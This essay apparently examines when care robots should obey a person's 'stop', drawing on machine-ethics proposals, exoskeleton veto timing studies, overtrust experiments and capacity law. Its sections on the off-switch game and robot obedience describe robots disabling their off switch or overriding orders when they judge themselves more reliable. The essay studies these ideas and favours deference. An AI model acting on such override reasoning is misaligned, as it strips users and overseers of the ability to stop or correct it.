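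The three duties can carry different weights, so the Andersons relied on the intuitions of ethics experts to decide such cases rather than on simple addition, which would favour persuasion by one point to zero. From four of these judgements, a program derived a rule that gave the correct answer in the other 14 cases. The Andersons later put their procedure into a small robot that reminds people to take medicine. A newer version notifies a doctor or nurse if missing a dose would cause any harm, but not if the patient would lose only a small benefit.

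Misselhorn objects that this is paternalism. Reasonable people weigh moral values differently, so it is doubtful that ethics experts have the authority to make binding decisions for someone else. When a decision mainly affects the person receiving care, that person's moral judgement should carry special weight. Adding opinion poll results, as the Andersons have also tried, would only combine the experts' view with the majority's.

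### Misselhorn's moral avatar

Misselhorn nevertheless thinks that care robots need to make some moral decisions. She starts from the common claim that they could let frail people stay in their own homes for longer, which only works if the robot does not need permanent supervision by a human caregiver. But an unsupervised robot will face moral choices. If its user has not moved for a while, it must decide whether to disturb her. It may also have to choose between sending her health information to a hospital and protecting her privacy. Misselhorn concludes that the robot needs some capacity for moral decision-making, but not consciousness or free will, and she does not think it could bear responsibility.

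This is a good argument against making a robot wait for human approval before every action. It does not justify ignoring a person who is present and objects, and Misselhorn does not use it that way. She proposes a "moral avatar", a robot that acts on its user's own moral values.

To build such a robot, researchers would first interview people who need care to learn which values matter to them, such as health, privacy and autonomy. Each user would then choose between options in imagined situations. The robot would infer from these choices how she ranks the values, and it would keep adjusting the ranking as it interacted with her. If she cared more about autonomy than health risks, it would intervene less. She could override its decisions at any time, because it might have misunderstood her. The robot would also monitor itself and switch off if it became unsafe.

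The medicine robot that Ramanayake and Nallur simulated also weighs autonomy against wellbeing, but they expect the care facility to choose the weights, whereas Misselhorn lets the user choose them. She limits her proposal to people who are physically frail but not cognitively impaired, so it excludes the people with dementia whose relatives wanted a firm robot.

Nobody can use an override while unconscious, which is when an unsupervised robot's decisions may matter most. The robot would then have to rely on what its user chose earlier. If she ranked privacy above safety, she may have been thinking about cameras in the bathroom, and she probably did not mean that the robot should leave her on the floor after a stroke. A direct question would often be more reliable, such as "If you don't answer me for ten minutes, whom should I call?" The robot could follow her answer without any moral reasoning,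 so a moral avatar would mainly be useful in situations that nobody had thought to ask about.

### The off-switch game

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, have studied mathematically when a robot should defer to a person. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues imagine a robot that is considering an action. The action has a value to the human, *U*, which the robot does not know for certain. The robot has three options:

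- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. The result is worth *U*.
- It can switch itself off. The result is worth 0.
- It can announce its plan and wait. The human either lets it proceed, which is worth *U*, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

The robot's program chooses the option with the highest expected value for the human. If she always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she will allow the action when *U* is positive and stop it when *U* is negative. Waiting is strictly better if the robot considers both a positive and a negative *U* possible.

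The result changes if the person giving the orders makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible, because it is clear what the car should do and her judgement is poor. They add that this reasoning clearly does not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Designers of care robots should keep that in mind, because a person who cannot walk may judge perfectly well whether she wants to be lifted.

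Suppose a robot is about to help a man walk to the bathroom. The walk has a 0.6 probability of going well, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 probability of hurting him, which is worth −10. If the robot goes ahead without letting him decide, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

Now suppose the robot defers to the man, and that with probability *e* he misjudges whether the walk would be good or bad for him. If the walk would go well, he allows it with probability 1 − *e*, which contributes 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10, or 6 − 6*e*. If it would hurt him, he mistakenly allows it with probability *e*, which contributes 0.4 × *e* × (−10), or −4*e*. Stopping the walk contributes nothing, so the total is 6 − 10*e*.

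Deferring is therefore better than acting only if *e* is below 0.4. Deferring is worth 6 if the man never makes a mistake, 5 if he is wrong one time in ten, and only 1 if he is wrong half the time, in which case the robot does better by acting.

The limit of 0.4 is also the probability that the robot is wrong to go ahead. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the robot should defer to anyone who makes mistakes less often than it would. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would defer only to people who are wrong less than 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model human error in more detail, assuming that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, but in their model too, a very confident robot has less reason to defer.

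Designers could make a robot defer more by making it less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a robot that is too uncertain will be too inefficient to be useful. For example, a feeding robot that asked for permission before every spoonful would let the soup go cold.

### When obedience costs something

The off-switch game covers a single decision, while *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to estimate what the person values, then takes the action that seems best for her based on that estimate, even if she ordered something else.

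A robot that has a correct model of a person and makes the best use of her orders will, on average, do at least as well as one that always obeys. It will do better unless her orders are always the best ones. The potential gain from disobeying is largest with people who make the most mistakes, but their orders also reveal less about what they want, so the robot learns more slowly.

The result depends heavily on which features the robot's model includes. Milli and colleagues ran simulations in which the value of an action depended on several features. A robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better than an obedient robot, but one whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had followed orders. They call this "rebellion regret". For example, a care robot's model might include health, comfort and punctuality but not dignity. If a woman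 refused to be lifted before she had put on her dressing gown, the robot would treat her refusal as a mistake.

As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and check whether its model can explain each as the best choice for a person with some set of preferences. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

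The robot in this model can go beyond refusing an order and take a different action instead, so it could respond to "stop" by carrying on. In the off-switch game, a robot can also disable its off switch. These models therefore give more support to carrying on after a stop order than the proposals about Mohammed's bag or the moral avatar do. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want robots to be uncertain enough to keep their off switches working, and Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should err on the side of obedience for now.

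### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation gives no weight to the man's right to make his own decision, even a bad one. The value of the walk can include his preferences, such as his dislike of the robot's voice. But if he refuses a walk that would have been good for him on balance, the model counts his refusal as an error.

Designers could subtract points whenever the robot overrides someone. The robot would then weigh the man's right against other benefits, and would still override him if the expected benefit were large enough. Those who want the person receiving care to have the last word would therefore reject this solution.

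The example also assumes that the robot's probabilities are correct. Suppose its software puts the chance of a good walk at 95% when it is really 60%, and the man judges wrongly 20% of the time. The robot goes ahead because, by its estimate, it is more reliable than he is. The walk is worth 2 on average, whereas deferring to him would have been worth 4.

A faulty sensor could have the same effect. If it fails to detect that a woman's arm is trapped, the robot will overestimate the value of continuing and treat her "stop" as a mistake. A separate stop circuit avoids this because it does not depend on the robot's estimate.

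Another limitation, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the robot in their game learns about the action's value only from the human's decision. A robot with other sources of information might have reason to disable the switch, find out more, and then decide whether to act.

### Why a stop deserves more deference

Defenders of a veto can grant that people make mistakes and that a robot may sometimes know better. They would reply that a veto protects a person's authority over her own life as well as her chances of a good outcome. If Marie refuses to walk to the window, her ulcer may heal more slowly, but she keeps the right to refuse tomorrow.

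Obeying a stop also makes sense because a mistaken stop usually does much less harm than a harmful walk, since the man can try again ten minutes later. The bathroom example treats the two errors as equally bad, with a loss of 10 points each. If a mistaken stop loses only 1 point, deferring to him is worth 6 − 4.6*e*, which is better than going ahead as long as *e* is below about 0.87. The robot should then let him stop it even if he is wrong most of the time.

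This reasoning fails where stopping is dangerous, as it can be mid-lift. Even then, the robot needs only enough freedom to reach a safe state. Predicting that the woman will be grateful later does not entitle it to finish the lift. The toddler in the car does not justify a general power to ignore stops either. Designers can decide beforehand that a small child is not a veto holder, so the car does not have to judge each press of the button.

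Refusing to start an action is easier to defend, particularly when the robot has noticed a danger that the person has missed. But a wrong refusal can do harm, for example by leaving someone without water or a painkiller. A robot that refuses should therefore give its reason and offer to call a person. Mohammed could then ask a care worker for his bag, and she could find out what he wants from it before deciding whether to bring it. If she also refused, he could make a complaint against her.

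## Whether anyone in a care setting can intervene in time

A robot that obeys every "stop" is still dangerous if the command comes too late. Somebody has to notice that something is wrong, understand what is happening, decide to intervene and reach a control, and the robot then needs time to come to rest. These delays add up, and the robot usually keeps moving throughout.

Suppose a care worker needs one second to notice that a resident's arm is trapped, another to see that the robot is causing it, half a second to decide and one and a half to reach the stop button. The robot then takes 0.3 seconds to halt. In those 4.3 seconds, a robot arm moving at 0.25 metres a second travels more than a metre. These figures are invented but fairly generous, because they assume the care worker is already standing beside the bed.

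### What goes wrong at each step

A resident who is awake is usually the first to notice their own pain. But a sedated resident may sleep through the start of an injury, and one with a damaged spinal cord may not feel that a foot has caught on the bed frame. A care worker then has to notice the problem, and at night she is probably in another room. A sensor could alert her, but false alarms make people less attentive to real dangers, as the Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) points out.

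Understanding what is wrong can take longer with a robot than with a hoist, because a robot's odd behaviour may be correct. If it pauses halfway through a lift, it could be waiting for the wheelchair, adjusting its hold or breaking down. A care worker who saw a robot like AIREC tighten its hold during a patient's spasm might at first think it was faulty. After seeing this ten times, she might assume that a real fault was normal too.

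Even someone who understands the danger may hesitate to intervene. Stopping a movement in mid-air has its own risks, and a resident may not want to make a fuss in front of the staff.

A person may also be physically unable to use the control. Someone with a weak grip may be unable to press a stiff button, and someone whose arms are pinned cannot press anything. Speech is an alternative, but it can fail too. *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026) reports that 5 of 29 sessions with an autonomous robot failed because of severe and persistent communication problems, including high rates of speech recognition failure. Software should recognise one agreed word more easily than the whole dialogues in those sessions, but a person in pain may gasp or scream instead of saying it.

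Calling for help means that someone else has to intervene in time. The Bioethics Commission quotes a woman who found her husband close to tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. No robot was involved, but a robot's alarm could go to the same busy staff. Even a care worker who responds at once needs about 18 seconds to walk 25 metres along a corridor, and a transfer from bed to wheelchair may be over by then. Unless she can stop the robot remotely, she can only deal with the consequences.

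The last delay comes from the robot itself. If it is holding someone, it may need several seconds to lower them to a safe place, however quickly it receives the command.

### An eye movement that stops a grasp

Researchers have measured vetoes directly in exoskeletons, motorised frames that people wear on a weak or paralysed hand or arm. The wearer imagines closing the hand or tries to close it, electrodes on the scalp pick up the change in brain activity, and the exoskeleton closes the fingers. Sometimes the software detects this signal when the wearer did not intend to close the hand. The wearer can then interrupt the grasp by glancing to one side, which electrodes beside the eyes detect.

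In *Enhancing brain-machine interface (BMI) control of a hand exoskeleton using electrooculography (EOG)*, Witkowski, Cortese and colleagues (2014) tested this with 12 healthy volunteers and a real hand exoskeleton. A green square was the signal to close the hand, and a red square was the signal to keep it still. When the volunteers controlled the exoskeleton with brain signals alone, the hand closed by more than a quarter in 45.9% of red-square trials. When they could also stop it with their eyes, this fell to 10.1%, and the largest unwanted movement fell from 62% of a full grasp to 28%. The veto hardly affected intended grasps. The exoskeleton took five seconds to close fully, so the volunteers had at least 1.25 seconds to stop it before it had closed by a quarter.

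*Feasibility and Safety of Bilateral Hybrid EEG/EOG Brain/Neural–Machine Interaction* (Nann, Peekhaus and colleagues, 2020) measured how quickly people could veto an exoskeleton's movement. Eight healthy people and four men with tetraplegia, which is paralysis affecting the arms and legs, controlled two simulated exoskeletons on a screen. When instructed to stop a closing hand as fast as possible, the healthy participants took 0.92 seconds on average and the men with tetraplegia took 0.78. Nann and colleagues considered the veto safe if it worked within two seconds, the time the hand needed to close completely. One of the four men averaged 1.47 seconds and sometimes exceeded the limit.

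The men with tetraplegia were probably not really faster. To avoid overburdening them, Nann and colleagues tested their stopping in a separate block of eye movement tasks, where it was easier to expect the command and react quickly. The healthy participants had to stop in the middle of a mixed series of commands. Nann and colleagues suspect that the system was poorly calibrated for the slow participant or that he was not attending to the task, either of which could easily happen in a care home.

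*Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control* (Crea, Nann and colleagues, 2018) reports longer times, but these are for starting movements, not stopping them. Seven healthy men each drank from a cup 20 times while wearing an exoskeleton on the right arm. The eye signals that started the arm's movement towards the cup or back to the table took an average of 1.49 seconds to register, and the brain signals that closed or opened the hand took 2.75 seconds. Participants could reset the system at any time by glancing left, but the study did not time this. It expressly leaves the reliability of different vetoes to future research.

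The same study reports hit rates of 94.3% for eye signals and 64.7% for brain signals, but the two are not directly comparable. An eye movement counted as a hit if the software detected it after an instruction. For brain signals, the rate is the share of short time segments in which the signal was strong enough, so it does not mean that a third of all attempts failed. The false alarm rates were 5.7% for eye signals and 17.0% for brain signals. A veto triggered by an ordinary glance at the door would stop the robot for no reason, perhaps while it was carrying someone.

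More recent work has moved from healthy volunteers to patients. *Hybrid Brain/Neural Exoskeleton Enables Bimanual ADL Training in Routine Stroke Rehabilitation* (Colucci, Vermehren and colleagues, 2025) tested a portable system with five stroke survivors. During calibration, the patients took an average of 0.74 seconds to move their eyes after the cue, and the software detected every movement. They then used the exoskeleton for ten everyday two-handed tasks. The veto was available throughout these tasks, but nobody timed it, because the patients chose when to move and there was no cue to measure from.

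*The Berlin bimanual test for stroke survivors (BeBiT-S)* (Vermehren, Colucci and colleagues, 2025) shows who might be unable to use such a veto. Of 24 stroke survivors, nine did not complete the test with the exoskeleton. Three could not follow how to control it, one could not move their eyes sideways and one was exhausted. The other four dropped out because of a technical problem, a poor fit or lack of time. The 24 participants had an average age of 56, and all had to be able to understand and follow instructions to join the study, a requirement many people in care homes could not meet.

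These studies show that an attentive, practised person who knows exactly when to stop a device can do so with an eye movement in about a second. Participants were following an instruction on the screen, so they mostly did not have to notice a problem, understand it and decide what to do. Their times are therefore closer to the minimum for a care robot than to a typical time.

### How far a robot moves in that time

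At 0.25 metres a second, the usual speed limit for an industrial robot arm while someone programs it at close range, a device travels about 37 centimetres in 1.49 seconds. This distance is only an illustration, because Crea and colleagues measured 1.49 seconds for starting a movement rather than stopping one. The table uses the stopping times from Nann and colleagues instead and adds two slower speeds. It leaves out braking because an exoskeleton on a screen has no weight to slow down.

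| Time to stop | At 0.25 m/s | At 0.10 m/s | At 0.05 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 s (average, men with tetraplegia) | 20 cm | 8 cm | 4 cm |
| 0.92 s (average, healthy participants) | 23 cm | 9 cm | 5 cm |
| 1.47 s (average, slowest man with tetraplegia) | 37 cm | 15 cm | 7 cm |
| 2.00 s (the study's safety limit) | 50 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm |

A further 20 centimetres of movement hardly matters when a robot is carrying a cup towards the wrong side of the table, but if its arm is already pressing on a woman's ribs, another 2 centimetres may break one. No one in these studies reacted fast enough to prevent that, even at the slowest speed listed.

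The robot therefore has to provide the protection against crushing itself, since it can limit its own force within milliseconds. The human veto is for problems that develop more slowly or that sensors miss. For example, a woman being lifted may feel faint, change her mind or see that the robot is about to put her down on her glasses.

### Whether people overrule robots at all

People may let a robot carry on even when they see a problem and have a working control within reach. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016) reports the best-known experiment on this. A robot guided each participant to a room, and then artificial smoke and a fire alarm simulated an emergency. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although half had seen it make mistakes on the way to the room.

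The emergency seems to have mattered, because Computerworld (2016) reported that in other experiments without one, participants did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), which builds on Robinette's work, still concludes that people tend to overtrust such a robot, but adds that researchers have left many factors unexplored. One is the influence of other people. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) describes a simulated emergency in which groups of people ran towards a different exit from the robot's, and most participants followed the crowd. New care home staff might likewise copy their colleagues, and rarely stop a robot if they have never seen anyone else do so.

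In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem, Lakatos and colleagues studied a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily and then made unusual requests, such as asking a guest to pour orange juice over a plant. Participants thought less of the faulty robot, but its faults had little effect on whether they did what it asked. It mattered more whether they could undo the result.

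Those experiments are a decade old, and people have since become more used to talking to machines. A newer study suggests that the tendency persists, at least in hypothetical situations. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a robot tells someone at four o'clock that it is time for their medicine, although the person remembers it being due at five. Asked to imagine themselves in that position, 113 said they would take the medicine at four and 53 at five.

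In some of the videos, the robot explained where its information came from and when somebody had changed it. This explanation lowered the share of people who thought the user had misremembered from half to 22%, and raised the share who suspected that another person had altered the schedule from 5% to 35%. But Wang and colleagues found that it had no significant effect on what people would do. Some would have followed the robot even though they suspected a malfunction or interference, so helping someone understand a problem does not necessarily lead them to intervene.

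Wang and colleagues call this overtrust, which may be slightly too strong a word, because a stored schedule is often more accurate than a person's memory and taking a tablet an hour early is usually harmless. The participants also had nothing at stake. Still, a care worker who doubts a robot's plan for a transfer faces a similar choice between her own judgement and a machine that normally has good information.

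A robot's manner can also raise trust without improving the result. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration*, people who worked with a more responsive robot gave it an average trust score of 67, compared with 39 for the control version. They were only slightly more accurate at the task, and the difference could easily have been chance. The comparison included just 24 people, too few to rule out a real improvement, but it is a reason not to treat a resident's liking for a robot as evidence that the robot is safe.

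Safety+Health's *‘Three strikes’* describes a University of Michigan study in which 240 people each worked with a robot that made mistakes. After three mistakes they had lost trust in the robot, and apologies, explanations, denials and promises did not fully restore that trust. This may be consistent with the findings of Salem and colleagues, whose participants also lost faith in the faulty robot but mostly kept doing what it asked. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will press a button.

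In all these experiments, people followed advice or worked alongside a robot, and none had to stop a machine that was holding someone. The tendency to go along with the robot could be even stronger when a robot is lifting a resident, because a carer can let the lift continue by doing nothing, whereas following a robot to an exit requires some action. On the other hand, a resident's cry of pain is a much clearer warning than a disagreement about when a tablet is due.

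### The ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job that are easy to automate and leave people with the rest, which is often harder. The operators also get less practice because they mostly watch the machine work. When it fails, they have to take over in a difficult situation with skills they rarely use, as happened to the pilots of Air France Flight 447.

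In a hypothetical care home, robots perform 80 transfers a day and 20 care workers share the supervision equally. If one transfer in 1,000 needs a human to stop it, the home has such an event every 12.5 days on average, and each care worker faces one about every 250 days. If the robots were ten times more reliable, each care worker would face one about every seven years, and many would leave the job before their first.

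The more reliable robot is still probably the better one. It fails a tenth as often, so residents would be worse off only if staff became more than ten times as likely to let a failure turn into an injury. But the home cannot count on staff reacting as well as they did when the robot was new. Staff may also forget how to move residents without the robot. If they stop it mid-lift, someone has to finish moving the resident, and a care worker who has not used a hoist for two years may struggle.

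The Bioethics Commission applies a version of Bainbridge's argument to care. It objects to splitting a task into an automatic part and a human remainder, as when a system registers falls and people handle everything else about keeping someone safe. It cites research on home telemonitoring in which safety depended on cooperation between older people, their relatives and carers. The service nevertheless discouraged older people from chatting with staff at the monitoring centre. Someone who talks to a woman every day is more likely to notice when she sounds confused, even if those chats may have looked like a waste of time.

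### Operators in another building

Some home robots have a human operator outside the home. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot that company employees can control remotely when its software cannot do a task. 1X says the employees need the owner's approval first. This arrangement partly avoids Bainbridge's problem, because a person who moves a robot's arms all day stays in practice. The problem returns if the same employee only monitors ten robots and takes over when one gets stuck.

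A remote operator sees only what the cameras show, and a blanket can hide a trapped hand. The picture and the operator's command also take time to arrive. If the two delays add up to half a second, which people often tolerate in video calls, a robot moving at 0.25 metres a second travels another 12.5 centimetres beyond the distance it covers while the operator reacts.

If the connection fails, the operator cannot stop the robot. Engineers usually have the operator's computer send a regular signal, and the robot goes to a safe state by itself when the signal stops arriving. A robot holding a person would have to lower them without the operator, so it needs that ability before anyone uses it for remotely controlled lifts.

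The resident's own stop command must also override the operator's commands. Otherwise a resident who objects to what a stranger is doing with the robot could only ask the stranger to stop.

### Evidence from hospitals and homes

Laboratory results are weak evidence of how often staff or residents stop a robot in time during ordinary care. In 2018, the Bioethics Commission reviewed the subject and found hardly any studies of how older people experience and use robots in real life. Homes and hospitals have more robots now, but a demonstration or a successful trial with one family cannot show how often rare failures occur.

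The commission describes a 2008 observational study by Mutlu and Forlizzi of a transport robot in a hospital. The robot frequently collided with hurrying doctors and nurses, or with wheelchairs left in corridors. It was also a nuisance on wards with demanding patients, because it arrived with food or laundry when nurses could not interrupt their work. A delivery robot can wait at such a moment, but a robot that needs a nurse to intervene may not be able to. The amount of attention staff could spare varied considerably between departments, so a result from a quiet ward may not apply to a busy one.

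In Suzhou, staff eventually took toileting back from the robot, but that does not show whether anyone could stop the robot during a single painful session.

Incident reports alone could not fill this gap, even if every home filed them, because they record injuries and a successful veto usually leaves nothing to report. They also rarely include how often people used the machine. Three injuries in 3,000 transfers would be alarming, but three in 300,000 might be better than the record of human carers. To judge a veto, researchers would need to know how many transfers took place, how many dangerous situations arose, how many of those somebody stopped, and how long that took.

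None of the studies described here gives those figures for a robot that lifts people. None of them timed a night carer going to another room, or a frail resident trying to stop a robot that was hurting her. A manufacturer that claims staff can always intervene should have to produce these measurements for its own robot.

### Which remedies would help

*Slower motion* has the most predictable effect, since halving the speed halves the distance the robot travels before a person reacts. The exoskeleton that took five seconds to close gave its wearers more time to react than the on-screen one that took two. But during a lift, halving the speed also doubles the time it takes to lower someone who is in pain. A robot could close its arms around someone slowly and move somewhat faster when it has to put her down.

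*A voice stop* suits people who cannot use their hands, but the failed sessions in the 2026 study suggest that it should not be the only way to stop the robot. The robot should stop when it hears a scream or any of a few short words. This will cause some false stops, which are harmless while the mattress still supports the resident but more troublesome once she is in the air.

*Wearable controls* save the time it takes to reach a button. With the eye movement veto, for example, the electrodes are already on the person's face. But both Crea and colleagues and Colucci and colleagues needed up to about 20 minutes to fit and calibrate their equipment. That may be reasonable before an hour of therapy, but few homes would do it before a transfer that takes ten minutes by hand. A button on a wristband is far more practical, provided that the resident is wearing it, remembers what it does and can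 press it. The exoskeleton studies don't show how many residents would manage that.

*Default pauses* put approval gates inside a movement, for example just before the resident leaves the mattress, so the robot stays still if nobody reacts. The resident and the care worker then have time to notice a trapped arm and decide what to do. *Responsible Personalisation* similarly recommends human approval before some actions that a robot starts on its own, but only as an untested design principle. The main danger is that after a hundred uneventful transfers, people may approve out of habit without looking. A few pauses at the riskiest moments are therefore probably better than one before every movement.

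Ordinary patient hoists often move only while someone holds down a button, so the hoist stops if the care worker faints or runs to another resident. A robot could work the same way, but a care worker would then have to stay beside it for the whole transfer, which would remove much of the saving in staff time.

*Drills* address the lack of practice that Bainbridge described. In the imaginary home with 20 care workers, a monthly drill would let each of them stop a robot twelve times a year instead of once every 250 days, or once every seven years. Staff could use a mannequin to practise both the stop and what to do afterwards. At least some drills should be unannounced, since people who expect a stop command react faster than they would on an ordinary shift. Drills should also include cases where the robot appears confident but is wrong, and the home should never reproach anyone for a stop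 that turns out to be unnecessary.

Recording the times from these drills would soon show whether a home's night staff can reach every room before a transfer ends. If they cannot, the home should keep the lifting robot switched off at night or pay for another carer.

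## Who may veto when the person lacks capacity or people disagree

A care home with enough staff to stop its robots in time must still decide whose "stop" counts. *Robotik* recommended a veto, but the main objection, which one of the book's co-authors reported in 2012, is that it presumes a cognitively fit patient. Many people in care homes have dementia. If only a reasoned refusal counted, they would have no veto, although they often need more help than other residents and find it harder to get away from a robot they dislike.

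In the German project WiMi-Care, an assistant robot offered drinks to care home residents, and those with diagnosed but not severe dementia got on with it very well. But accepting a drink from a robot is a much simpler decision than agreeing to let it lift you.

### Capacity for one decision at a time

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, capacity means being able to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. A person lacks capacity for that decision if an impairment of their mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up, or communicate their choice. Before concluding that someone lacks capacity, staff must take all practicable steps to help them decide.

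A woman with dementia may be unable to judge a contract that lets a robot record her movements for years, but she may still understand a care worker who points at the robot and explains that either it can lift her into her chair or he can, using the hoist. She needs to understand the main facts and the likely consequences of each choice, but not how the robot was trained to grip. Her decision is still valid if she later forgets the conversation, because she only has to remember the information while she decides.

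Capacity can also fluctuate. Someone who decides sensibly in the morning may be confused and frightened by evening, and a bladder infection can confuse an old person for a week. If a home records a resident as "lacks capacity" on the day she moves in, and the robot ignores her refusals from then on, the home takes away decisions she can still make. Staff should instead record which decision the assessment covered and when they will repeat it.

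Poor communication can look like incapacity. Stegner and Mutlu's *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) describes a caregiver talking loudly into the ear of a resident who was very hard of hearing. If a robot asked her a question in an ordinary voice, she might not answer, and staff might wrongly conclude that she had not understood.

### Resistance without consent

A person who cannot consent may still object clearly, by pushing the robot's arm away, stiffening or crying. Consent requires understanding, but she can feel fear or pain without it, and either is a good reason to stop. However, her resistance does not show whether she objects to the robot, its cold arms, the blanket slipping off her legs, or getting up at all.

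When a resident can't say what she wants, someone who knows her has the best chance of finding out. A caregiver told Stegner and Mutlu that residents' preferences, such as the order of the blankets on the bed, were not in their medical records, so each caregiver had to learn them over time. The caregiver or a colleague also had to check on residents with cognitive problems who never used their call lights. These residents would probably not use a stop button either, so a robot would have to treat struggling, crying and pulling away as possible vetoes. A nurse who doesn't know the resident might not interpret these signs much better than the robot.

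Staff and relatives can also explain a refusal away. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues criticise their own project, ACCOMPANY, because it tended to assume that a user who resisted the robot's prompts wanted someone to do the activity with her. They argue that nobody would normally interpret a younger adult's refusal that way, so there must be special reasons for doing so with an older adult. They were writing about people without significant cognitive impairment. Dementia may sometimes provide such a reason, but staff would need evidence, for example that a woman who shouts at the robot calms down whenever a care worker holds her hand.

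English law already gives people who lack capacity a veto, but only in research. Under section 33 of the Mental Capacity Act, researchers may not do anything to a participant who cannot consent if she appears to object, unless they intend it to protect her from harm or to reduce pain or discomfort. If she indicates in any way that she wants to leave the study, they must withdraw her without delay. A care home resident who lacks capacity therefore has a stronger veto during a research trial of a lifting robot than after the home buys it. The home could close this gap by applying the research rule to everyday use.

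A person's earlier wishes may conflict with her present refusal. Suppose a woman wrote at 70 that she would rather have a robot wash her than a stranger, and at 84 she screams whenever it comes near. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people formed while competent should govern their care in dementia, because those wishes express the values that shaped their lives. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should give more weight to the interests the person has now. Dworkin's view seems to favour using the robot, but the woman presumably wanted a dignified wash, and a robot that terrifies her does not provide one. Her note gives carers good reason to try the robot first but little reason to force it on her.

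### Supported and substitute decisions

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK and Germany ratified in 2009, recognises that people with disabilities "enjoy legal capacity on an equal basis with others". Legal capacity, the ability to hold and exercise rights, differs from the mental ability that the English test measures. States must give people the support they need to exercise their legal capacity. Safeguards must ensure that measures relating to legal capacity respect the person's will and preferences, are free of conflicts of interest, last as short a time as possible, and undergo regular independent review.

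In *supported* decision-making, others help the person, but she decides. A friend could watch a demonstration of the robot with her, put the home's explanation into shorter sentences, and tell the nurse that turning her head away means no. In *substitute* decision-making, someone else decides for her. In 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to replace substitute decisions with supported ones. If serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee wants others to follow the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences rather than her best interests. Its view is not binding, and many countries still allow substitute decisions.

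Critics object that interpreting the wishes of someone who can no longer express a view is still a substitute decision. Even so, it can lead to a different choice than a judgement of the person's best interests would. Suppose the robot is slightly safer than a hoist, but the woman has distrusted machines all her life and would probably have preferred a care worker to be in control. The best interpretation of her preferences then favours the hoist, even though her best interests, understood as her physical safety, favour the robot.

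English law uses a best-interests standard but defines it more broadly than safety. Staff may care for someone who lacks capacity if they reasonably believe the care is in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values, involve her as far as they can, and consult her family where practicable and appropriate. In 2013, the UK Supreme Court held that decision-makers should look at the matter from the patient's point of view, although her wishes carry weight without binding them.

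A daughter has no authority over her mother's care merely because she is her daughter. While the mother still has capacity, she can give her daughter a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare, which lets the daughter make decisions that her mother no longer can. Otherwise a court can appoint the daughter as a deputy. The mother can also make a binding refusal of some medical treatment in advance. Being lifted out of bed is usually ordinary care rather than medical treatment, so a written refusal to be lifted by a robot would normally count only as strong evidence of her wishes.

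German guardianship law gives present wishes more weight. A court can appoint a guardian for areas of life that an adult cannot manage because of illness or disability. It cannot do so against her free will or if someone with a power of attorney can manage them equally well. The UN committee criticised the system in 2015 as incompatible with the convention. Since a reform took effect in 2023, section 1821 of the Civil Code has required guardians to support the person's own decisions and represent her only where necessary. They must follow her wishes, with two main exceptions. They need not follow a wish that would seriously endanger her or her property if her condition prevents her from recognising the danger or acting accordingly. They also need not follow a wish that they cannot reasonably be expected to carry out.

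A woman with dementia who hates the robot's voice should therefore normally get the hoist in Germany. She probably should in England too, because staff there must consider whether a less restrictive option would achieve the same purpose. The two systems are more likely to differ if the robot is somewhat better for her and she still refuses it, because English staff could more easily conclude that the benefit outweighs her dislike.

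### When a robot restrains someone

The Mental Capacity Act defines restraint as using or threatening force to do something that a person resists, or restricting her freedom of movement whether or not she resists. By that definition, a robot restrains a woman if it keeps hold of her while she pushes it away, or if it stands in her doorway to keep her in the room, even if she never tries to leave. A robot that walks beside her and tells her the way to the dining room does not restrain her, but one that steers her there by the elbow while she pulls towards the garden does. Taking away her walking frame might also restrain her.

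Restraining a resident who lacks capacity can be lawful if the person responsible reasonably believes that it is in her best interests and necessary to prevent harm to her. The restraint must also be proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of that harm. A late breakfast for the other residents or an injury to the care worker's back does not count as harm to her.

A robot cannot hold a reasonable belief, so a person must hold it. A care worker beside the bed can judge whether a lift is necessary that morning, but a manager who programs a robot to block a doorway every night cannot know, months later, whether the woman is heading for the stairs or the toilet. It would usually be better for the robot to call a member of staff, follow her at a distance and keep the way clear.

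Moving to a safe state after she says "stop" is easier to justify. If the robot is holding her in mid-air, lowering her prevents a fall and takes only a few seconds. Continuing to the wheelchair because it is nearly breakfast time would need a different justification.

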